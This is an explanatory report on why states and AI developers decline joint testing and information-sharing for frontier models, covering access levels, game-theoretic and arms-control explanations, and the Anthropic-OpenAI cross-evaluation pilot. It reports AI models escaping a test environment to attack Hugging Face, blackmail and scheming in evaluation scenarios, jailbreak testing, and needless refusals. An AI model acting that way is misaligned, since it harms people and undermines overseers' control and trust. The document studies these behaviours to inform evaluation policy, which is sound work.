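# Why states and AI developers decline joint testing and information-sharing for frontier models, and what would change that

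## What are states and AI developers being asked to share, and with whom?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A small number of companies, called developers, train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

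Developers test these models with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One evaluation might measure whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, another whether it can break into a computer network. Developers run many of these tests themselves and decide how much of the results to publish. In joint testing, a party other than the developer would run, design or observe the tests under an agreement, which would loosen the developer's control over testing and publication. Information-sharing is the broader request that developers and governments tell outside parties what they know about a model's dangers.

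Demand for outside testing grew after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in outside reviewers, and that Anthropic did the same after incidents of its own. By September, the chief executives of both companies supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*.

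### What there is to share

The requests cover five kinds of information, and a rival could do very different things with each.

Test results seem the safest of these to share, though the risk depends on how much detail they include. A disclosure can be close to harmless, as when OpenAI attested only that its internal results in one evaluation did not contradict those of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. If a developer shares a score, competitors can learn how far ahead or behind they are. Full transcripts may contain details about particular pathogens, weak points in a model's safeguards, or the design of the software that the developer builds around the model to improve its performance, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

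Test methods can be worth more to a rival than the results. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, evaluators use elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance, and those techniques work just as well for someone who wants a better model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of instructing a model to "think step by step". The instruction is useful in evaluations, but it also raised performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their products. Bucknall and colleagues also worry about the tests themselves, because a good measure of a dangerous capability lets anyone trying to build that capability track their progress.

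Incident reports describe events in which a model caused harm or escaped control, or in which someone stole it. Some developers already have to file them. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting window of about 72 hours, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. A useful report has to explain which defence failed, so it can also help attackers until someone repairs that defence.

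Threat data describes who tried to misuse a model, what they tried, which accounts they used, and how the developer noticed. Attackers who learn how they were noticed can change their habits. Sharing between governments exposes more. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating the damage AI-assisted hacking could do to a country may require detailed knowledge of that country's digital infrastructure, which it would not want an adversary to have.

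Training details come closest to a recipe for building the model. They include the make-up of the training data, how the developer filtered it, and how it made the model refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator can use these details to guess which hazardous subjects the model has learned. But a competitor can use them to copy the method, and an attacker can use them to look for gaps in the safety training.

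### How deep the access goes

How well an outsider can answer a question, such as whether a model can help build a weapon, depends on how much access the developer gives. Five levels of access recur in proposals and agreements.

API access is the shallowest kind. The outsider sends queries over a network and reads the answers, much as a paying customer does. That is enough to learn how the product behaves and to find some of the prompts that defeat its safeguards. It is a poor way to learn what the underlying model could do, because the model may refuse tasks it is able to do, and because no one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The developer's risk is modest, since the model never leaves its servers, but a rival can collect the answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Charnock and colleagues note that if the interface also returns the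 probability the model gave to each possible next word, a skilled user can infer details of the model's size and architecture.

The next level of access is to a version of the model with some or all of the safeguards removed. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had API access to both the final model and a "railfree" version. It could also read the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. This access lets an evaluator begin to tell whether a model cannot do something dangerous or will not do it, which is most of what an evaluator wants to know about a dangerous capability. It also creates risks for the developer, because a malicious evaluator could use the less restricted model to help with a cyberattack, and even an honest one may find behaviour that embarrasses the company.

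Developers are also asked to share internal records, in varying detail. For a developer's own evaluations, Charnock and colleagues describe a scale that runs from yes-or-no attestations, through descriptions of method and sample size, to full reports and transcripts. METR's access when reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports fell between these extremes. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could draw on five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Records let an outsider check whether a company's public claims match what it knows. But sharing them also exposes trade secrets, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

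A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An outsider with direct access to them can watch the model's internal activity, retrain it and look for abilities that questioning from outside misses. Charnock and colleagues regard this level of access as the most accurate basis for an evaluation and the most dangerous for the developer. Even if the developer never hands over the weights, detailed readings of the model's internals can help someone reconstruct parts of it. A developer can lower the risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting evaluators work on site or through a controlled interface.

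Employee-like presence means embedding an outside evaluator in the company. Going by the access types that Brundage and colleagues list, the evaluator might see approval emails and message threads, attend meetings and talk casually with staff. This access can show an outsider whether a safety team's objection delayed a release or was overruled. The developer can no longer decide in advance which facts the evaluator will come across. This level gives the deepest view of the organisation, but not necessarily of the model, since an evaluator who sits in on meetings may still have no permission to access the weights.

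The value of any kind of access also depends on how long it lasts. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. An outsider may therefore learn less from five days of generous access than from a month of plain API access.

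### Who would receive it

What a disclosure costs depends on the recipient, and four pairings raise fairly separate problems.

When one developer shares with another, the recipient is unusually able to find faults in the model and to profit from what it finds. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

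When a developer shares with a government or an outside evaluator, the recipient does not sell a competing model but may regulate the company or publish bad news about it. This is the most active of the four pairings. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing has found safety problems which developers then fixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. No Chinese developers were in that group. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records no company involvement in those of DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family, but this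 does not show that the companies were asked and refused.

Allied governments have fewer reasons to distrust each other, but much of what they would exchange belongs to companies. Their best-known joint effort is the American and British institutes' test of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Governments have not yet agreed on a common definition of a serious AI incident or a common deadline for reporting one, although the GCSP commentary argues that national rules are converging.

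Sharing is hardest between rival governments. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety and judged two to be less risky: research on how to verify claims about AI systems, and the writing of shared protocols. They judged evaluations to be one of the two harder areas, partly because joint tests may give the other side privileged access to the models and the systems that run them. Joint testing, which advocates most often want from rivals, is therefore among the things rivals have most reason to avoid. The United States and China have agreed only to communicate. At their September 2026 summit, they set up a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November, and promised a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

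| Pairing | An arrangement that exists | One refused or left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and developer | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's public models, summer 2025 | A binding agreement between the two companies for further cross-testing, under negotiation in 2026 |
| Developer and government or outside evaluator | METR's pilot with four American developers, early 2026 | The EU code's 20-business-day test window; some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week |
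| Allied governments | The US-UK test of OpenAI's o1, 2024 | A common definition of a serious incident and a common reporting deadline |
| Rival governments | The US-China dialogue on AI, set up in September 2026 | The US-China incident channel, agreed at the same summit but without a public threshold for using it |

### Four ways of declining

Almost none of the entries in the right-hand column are outright refusals. Four kinds of declining are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence and probably call for different remedies.

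Open refusal is the rarest kind, but it is the easiest to study because it usually comes with a reason. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, President Donald Trump has made clear that the United States should not share its technological lead with China. Companies sometimes refuse openly too. In 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic's stated reason was that OpenAI had broken the commercial terms of use, so the episode is evidence about competition more than about safety testing.

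States can delay talks without announcing that they are doing so. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without another official round.

Narrowing means agreeing to a request but limiting its terms. The proposed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would cover only models already on sale, allow access only through an API, and bar each company from keeping the other's data. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, adds that nobody had presented even this as a finished deal. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a milder case. METR had good access by the standards of the field, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications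 and legal staff before publishing its post.

Cases where a party agrees but doesn't follow through are the hardest to identify, because it takes time to tell a broken promise from a delayed one. Brundage and colleagues describe developers' compliance with their voluntary commitments as uneven. The US and China could also fail to follow through on their incident channel, though it is much too new to judge. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

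Except where states or developers refuse openly, their motives mostly have to be inferred, and the same act can fit several motives. A developer that gives evaluators five days with a new model may be guarding secrets, or it may just have a release date to meet and too few staff to support evaluators for a month.

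## Why would a party refuse an arrangement that could benefit both sides?

Two developers might not tell each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, even when both know that sharing this information would make them both safer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard explanations for this, and research on arms control adds a third.

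In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. A developer that reads its rival's incident reports but withholds its own gets the warnings and avoids the embarrassment of disclosure. Both developers can reason this way, so neither shares its reports, and both end up worse off than if they had. In an assurance game, each party would keep the deal if it were sure the other would too, but they refuse because they are unsure. A third explanation, from arms control, is that a party may want the deal and expect the other side to honour it, but find that proving its own compliance would reveal so much that the deal is not worth it.

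### Temptation and mistrust

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries consider pausing frontier AI development. Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. They split control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, so each is tempted to break a joint pause.

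Gan states that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so the numbers only illustrate the logic. Gan does not consider the case where one country racing alone is as dangerous as two racing together. If the chance of catastrophe were 40% either way, the same formulas would give the lone racer only 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2. That is less than it would get from a mutual pause, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

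| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country: prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the first country: assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The first advances, the second pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The first pauses, the second advances | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). In the assurance game, each country does best by copying the other, so either a mutual pause or a mutual race would hold once both had reached it.

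Promises do little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side has a reason to break them. Cheating has to become less rewarding, which usually requires monitoring and some penalty. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating in time gets a payoff of 1.0, the same as in a mutual race, and a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating no better than complying. That threshold is surprisingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Repeated dealings can also help. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points to reciprocity, in which each side answers cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating. But reciprocity works only if each side can tell whether the other has cooperated or cheated.

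In an assurance game, neither side gains by cheating on a partner that cooperates, so reassurance through frequent contact, visible first steps and better information about what the other side wants may be enough. The planned US-China incident channel could then do some good even without inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would be tempted to learn about the other's incidents through the channel without reporting its own.

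Researchers disagree about which game describes rivalry between states over AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger while harm from misaligned AI is further off. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, make any loss of control catastrophic, and give enormous power to whoever ran it at home.

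The two positions may each be right under different conditions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are close in capability and fear losing control of AI less than they fear losing the race, both race. As the feared cost of losing control rises, the situation can turn into an assurance game, and if it rises far enough, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. In an intermediate case, the leader would pause but the laggard would take the opportunity to race. People who disagree about which game the parties are playing are therefore partly disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

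All of this work concerns races to build AI. Joint testing is a much smaller commitment. Each side has less to gain from cheating and less to lose if the other side cheats, so the temptation to cheat is probably weaker than in these models.

The arrangement may also offer no mutual benefit, a situation game theorists call deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player earns 2 per round if both cut corners on safety and only 1 if both are careful. Players earn more overall from mutual care only once the accumulated risk from cutting corners passes about 13%. Monitoring and reassurance do not help players who believe the risk is lower. They would need new evidence of the danger or some other reward for taking part.

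### When openness is the expensive part

States seldom use monitoring to escape the prisoner's dilemma, even though it seems to be a general solution. If each side can see the other cheat and can respond in time, neither needs to trust the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off, which arises because the openness that proves compliance also exposes secrets that a rival can use.

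Their model has two states, one that could arm and one that could monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either makes an offer on the issues that divide them or takes some costly action, such as war or an arms build-up of its own. The other state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to try to arm, which is costly and may fail. If it stays closed, its rival can detect an attempt only through means such as spying and satellite images. Opening up makes detection more likely, but it may also improve the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of inspections, which they expect to be tiny compared with the cost of arming. In their appendix, both states can arm and monitor, and the main results still hold.

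Without a deal, the state arms. It also stays closed, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the arming, which both sides know about in this part of the model.

A deal has to clear two hurdles, and the first is a transparency requirement. Write τ for the chance that the rival detects an attempt to arm, λ for the chance that an attempt succeeds, and k for its cost. Let G be the gain from becoming armed instead of suffering the punishment for cheating, S the value that the deal creates by avoiding arms and conflict, and δ the weight that the states give to the next round. The state will comply if

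δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward a cheater would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. A cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become obvious, or if it fails and the rival detects it. Better detection (a higher τ) makes the condition easier to meet, and no deal holds below some minimum level of detection. If spies and satellites already provide that level, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which has no inspections.

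If verifying a deal requires a state to open up, doing so can put its security at risk. The more the monitoring state learns, the more it could gain by using that knowledge to attack or out-arm the other. Past some level of openness, the monitoring state would rather do that than keep the deal. It cannot credibly promise to hold back, so the other state refuses to open up that far. A deal is possible only if verification requires no more openness than the monitored state can safely allow.

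Coe and Vaynman then prove that if openness revealed nothing useful beyond compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the watching state would see any arming as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without a deal. It would therefore lose nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save the cost of arming for as long as the deal held. So in this model, temptation alone cannot explain a refusal, and inspection would have to reveal something useful besides compliance.

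Gan's model makes nearly the opposite simplification, treating monitoring as something that uses resources but exposes no secrets. In that model, doubling the amount of resources required is enough to rule out cooperation from the start. AI testing probably both uses resources and exposes secrets, since a developer has to find staff to support the evaluators and decide what they may see.

### A worked example

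An invented example shows how the openness needed to deter cheating can exceed what a party will accept. The party gets 0 with no deal and 10 from a deal it keeps. Cheating brings it 16 if nobody notices and 0 if inspectors catch it. The party's openness, t, ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. Openness also exposes the party's secrets, which reduces its gain by 40t whether it cheats or not.

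Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a party that complies and 16(1 − t) to one that cheats, where t is the level of openness to inspection. Either way, the party loses 40t by exposing its secrets. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if 10 ≥ 16(1 − t), or t ≥ 0.375. Joining and complying is at least as good as staying out if 10 − 40t ≥ 0, or t ≤ 0.25. No level of openness meets both conditions. At 0.25, the party would accept inspection but then prefer to cheat. At 0.375, it would have no reason to cheat, but it would be giving up secrets worth 15 for a deal worth 10.

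Better inspection technology could halve the harm from exposure, to 20t, without making inspectors any better at catching cheats. The party would then accept openness up to 0.5, and any level from 0.375 to 0.5 would support a deal.

A payment can also create a range of t in which the party would both join and comply. Suppose the party receives 5 for taking part and forfeits it if the inspectors catch it cheating. Complying now brings 15 and undetected cheating 21, so the party complies if 15 ≥ 21(1 − t), or t ≥ 0.286. It joins if 15 ≥ 40t, or t ≤ 0.375. The payment raises the maximum t by making the party willing to reveal more, and the forfeit lowers the minimum by giving it more to lose. If the party could keep the 5 even after the inspectors caught it, the minimum would stay at 0.375, the same as the maximum, leaving no room for error.

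The example leaves out whether the other side would be willing to pay. It also treats the loss from exposure as fixed, while in Coe and Vaynman's model the harm depends on what the inspecting side does with the information. An enforceable limit on how inspectors use what they learn could therefore reduce the harm, even if they saw just as much.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

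Iraq is the most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the inspections that could have shown this. Most of the trouble concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to the office because its job was to hide weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam personally. The United States was meanwhile encouraging attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured private recordings, which are unusually good evidence of motive, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that the inspectors' requests posed to the regime. High-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this misreading contributed to the 2003 war. However, Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which would have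 been another reason to keep inspectors at a distance.

Between the two world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Armies and air forces were harder to track because conscripts and aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military use. Inspectors had shown in defeated Germany that such forces could be monitored, but Britain would not accept the same treatment. Its military stocks had run dangerously low, and the head of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain also worried that if France, its partner, saw how little it had, the French might stop believing in its promise to defend them. Fear of exposing weakness can therefore stop friendly governments from sharing information too.

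In a 1951 estimate cited by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also disclose more American secrets. Negotiations in 1964 to freeze the number of missiles and bombers failed over inspections. The 1972 SALT I agreement succeeded without inspections by limiting missile launchers, which satellites could count. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles but then concluded it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty banning those missiles used narrower inspections that shielded unrelated secrets, an early form of managed access.

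This evidence is limited because researchers can judge how severe the trade-off was only from what officials said about it, and officials who dislike a treaty can always call inspection spying. Governments also bluff. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Internal documents are a better guide than public positions, but most of those available for the Cold War are American. The three cases are strong evidence that the trade-off is real and common, but weaker evidence of how often it was the deciding factor.

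### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Some weapons have been much easier to limit than others, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces this to two features of the technology. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to see more, which raises the minimum access needed to verify compliance (the "floor", in Coe and Vaynman's terms). The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When that use is widespread, inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others, so a state can safely allow them less access (a lower "ceiling").

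Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these features, some more than once as the technology changed, and compared attempts to control them.

| | Few uses | Many uses across military and civilian life |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits, with several ways to verify them | Warships and aircraft: limits, verified by intelligence or restricted inspections |
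| Military use hard to recognise | Production of nuclear material: limits, with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why the two features should be considered separately. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. Many states let them in, partly because inspecting a plant reveals little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. Anti-satellite weapons were a harder problem. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites had become central to both armed forces and commerce. Three rounds of talks between the superpowers failed. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases like this, where military use is hard to recognise and the technology is widely used.

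Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, but by the early 1970s it kept missiles in silos and launched spacecraft from open pads. Satellites improved over the same years, so this one case cannot show how much each change contributed.

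Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings to tell them apart. Because AI is spreading into so many products and weapons, that access could expose a great deal. They suggest that states agree to ban certain uses of AI rather than restrict who may have it, although a government could then respond only after the damage was done. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, is more dismissive. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap is a category error.

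The prediction about AI is an extrapolation, however, because Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only support or improve weapons from their data, and AI mostly belongs in that group. States have made no agreements to limit the excluded technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe think this is partly because restraint would bring little benefit.

A state's willingness to accept inspection also depends on which part of AI inspectors examine. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places the computing power used for training somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide because it needs buildings, electricity and cooling. But the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and its usage records could show how quickly a country can mobilise. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a state that worries about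 spying hands over less data, the other side becomes less sure of its compliance and asks for more access, and the worry about spying grows. Better AI tools speed this up because they help inspectors work out secrets from harmless-looking records as well as detect violations.

### How well does the theory fit AI testing?

Unlike inspecting a missile factory, testing a commercial model through an API exposes little, apart from the risk of distillation. Coe and Vaynman's arms control model implies that, in such cases, parties who would benefit from a deal should be able to reach one. So when a developer refuses even API testing, the trade-off between transparency and security is probably not the main reason. Staff time, legal worries, fear of bad publicity or lack of interest are more likely reasons. The theory better fits requests for deeper access, such as to internal records or weights.

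AI testing also gives honest developers a direct benefit that the arms control model leaves out. Arms inspectors look for violations that the inspected party may already know about, whereas evaluators often look for faults that the developer has missed. The developer can then fix what they find, as some have done after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. Developers can still cheat, for instance by submitting a different model from the one they sell.

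A developer should be able to safely reveal more to an evaluator in its own country than a state can reveal to a rival. In Coe and Vaynman's account, a state refuses inspection because nobody can hold the inspecting state to a promise not to exploit what it learns. A developer and a private evaluator can sign a non-disclosure agreement that a court will enforce, as OpenAI and METR did. This may partly explain why testing by outside evaluators is so much more common than testing between rival governments. A contract helps less with a government evaluator, which may later regulate the company based on what it saw.

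Some refusals are unrelated to inspection. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers show little interest in arms control mainly because their leaders do not think they lose much by going without it. During the Cold War, leaders changed their minds only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Leaders may also hold out because a government that looks eager for a deal invites the other side to demand concessions elsewhere. Daley adds that a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has no incentive to give rivals early warning of its progress. NIPP instead suspects the country that is behind, arguing that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up.

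A party protecting secrets and a party that sees no benefit may both object that testing is too intrusive. A less intrusive offer would help tell them apart. The party protecting secrets should become more willing to take part, while the one that sees no benefit is likely to find another objection.

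## Why do rival developers hesitate to test each other's models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried an unusually mild form of joint testing, in which each company ran its own safety tests on models that the other already sold to the public. They ran the tests in June and early July 2025, and both published their findings on 27 August. In early 2026 they discussed a binding agreement to run similar tests again, but it is still unclear whether they signed it.

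### The exercise of summer 2025

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

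Both worked through the public API. Each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models that would have interrupted the other's tests. The models still had the refusals they had learned in training, so each developer had more access than a customer gets but less than METR had a year later with the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic mostly looked for bad behaviour in long, invented situations. One copy of Claude played the user and made up the surroundings, such as a company's files, and another scored the conversations, usually without knowing which model it was scoring. OpenAI tested whether Claude put a developer's standing instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), invented facts, or schemed. To test for scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research built 13 simulated tasks and ran each 100 times. In one task, a model promises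 a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that breaking the promise would bring a much better result.

| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with clearly harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude Opus 4; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the more cautious models |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
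| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional company | 9% of runs for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a modified scenario |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret from the user | Perfect scores for both Claude models and o3 |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 gave more right answers and more invented ones |
| OpenAI | Scheming in the 13 simulated tasks | Almost no difference between the two companies; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best |

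Anthropic and OpenAI each published results favorable to the other. Anthropic's researchers judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as their own models, and OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. A rival's test is therefore not necessarily hostile, although each company knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models.

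The comparisons were rough. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and in about 6% of conversations GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using the software's tools. OpenAI had developed nearly all of its scheming tasks by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. Its automatic grader also marked some of Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage on one jailbreak test.

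Anthropic could not use any test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's software did not work well with the API that o3-pro required. Both companies studied how models tend to behave in difficult situations, but neither tried to estimate how likely those situations were or how much damage a model could do. Governments can therefore learn little from the exercise about what worries them most, which is how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

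The findings also came too late for either company to raise concerns about the other's models before release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after testing ended but before the results were published, and Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.1. Both companies said the exercise had helped them, and each could use what it learned to improve its next model.

### The draft agreement of 2026

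*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published by the technology news site The Information on 21 September 2026, reported that the companies had worked on a legally binding version of their pilot. Its terms otherwise largely followed the pilot's, except for a ban on keeping the other company's data. The terms excluded unreleased models, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

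The agreement's exclusion of unreleased models is a serious gap. In *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the South Korean broadcaster SBS describes the OpenAI system behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as unreleased. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the agreement in the spring, it would not have given Anthropic access to that system.

Accounts conflict on what happened to the agreement. Mint and Rai wrote in September as though the two companies were still negotiating. The Information wrote in its headline that they had neared a deal. SBS reported that lawyers were finalising the terms early in the year, and that a person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the agreement before the July attack. Three days after the first report, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they had abandoned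 it.

These accounts don't deserve equal weight. Mint and Rai both relied on The Information, so their use of the present tense is not independent evidence that talks continued. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of press coverage, which said the companies had dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". It seems safe to say that the companies negotiated in early 2026, that lawyers were involved and that the talks reached an advanced stage. Nobody has established publicly whether the companies signed the agreement, dropped it or left it unfinished. Both companies declined to comment.

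If they did drop it, the reason is also unknown. Ehsan infers from the companies' incentives that the reasons may include concerns about trade secrets, distillation and legal liability.

### What a rival's test could cost

The best-documented obstacle is the work involved. Bowman and colleagues wrote that coordinating directly with another developer "demands substantial logistical investment" and often requires expertise in models the testers don't know well. They expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, and thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers for the same effort. OpenAI called the evaluations "overall straightforward to run", though it wanted more standard test software. The difference may come partly from the tests themselves, since Anthropic's staff had to make sense of thousands of long simulated conversations.

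Staff time is the only one of these obstacles that either company has publicly given as a reason to do less cross-testing. It probably explains why the pilot did not become routine. It is less likely to explain what happened to the 2026 agreement, because by then both companies had been willing to assign a team of lawyers to the idea.

Testing could hurt either side by revealing its methods. The tester learns where the rival's model fails and, as Ehsan points out, what its abilities and safeguards are. The tester's prompts also pass through the rival's servers, where the rival could record them and learn how the tests work. A ban on keeping "the other's data" could cover both the model's answers and the tester's prompts, depending on how the lawyers defined data.

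There is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI want each other's secrets. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, using some of the same banks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, executives at each company pressed their advisers for insight into the other's plans. Some banks set up internal barriers between the teams serving them in response.

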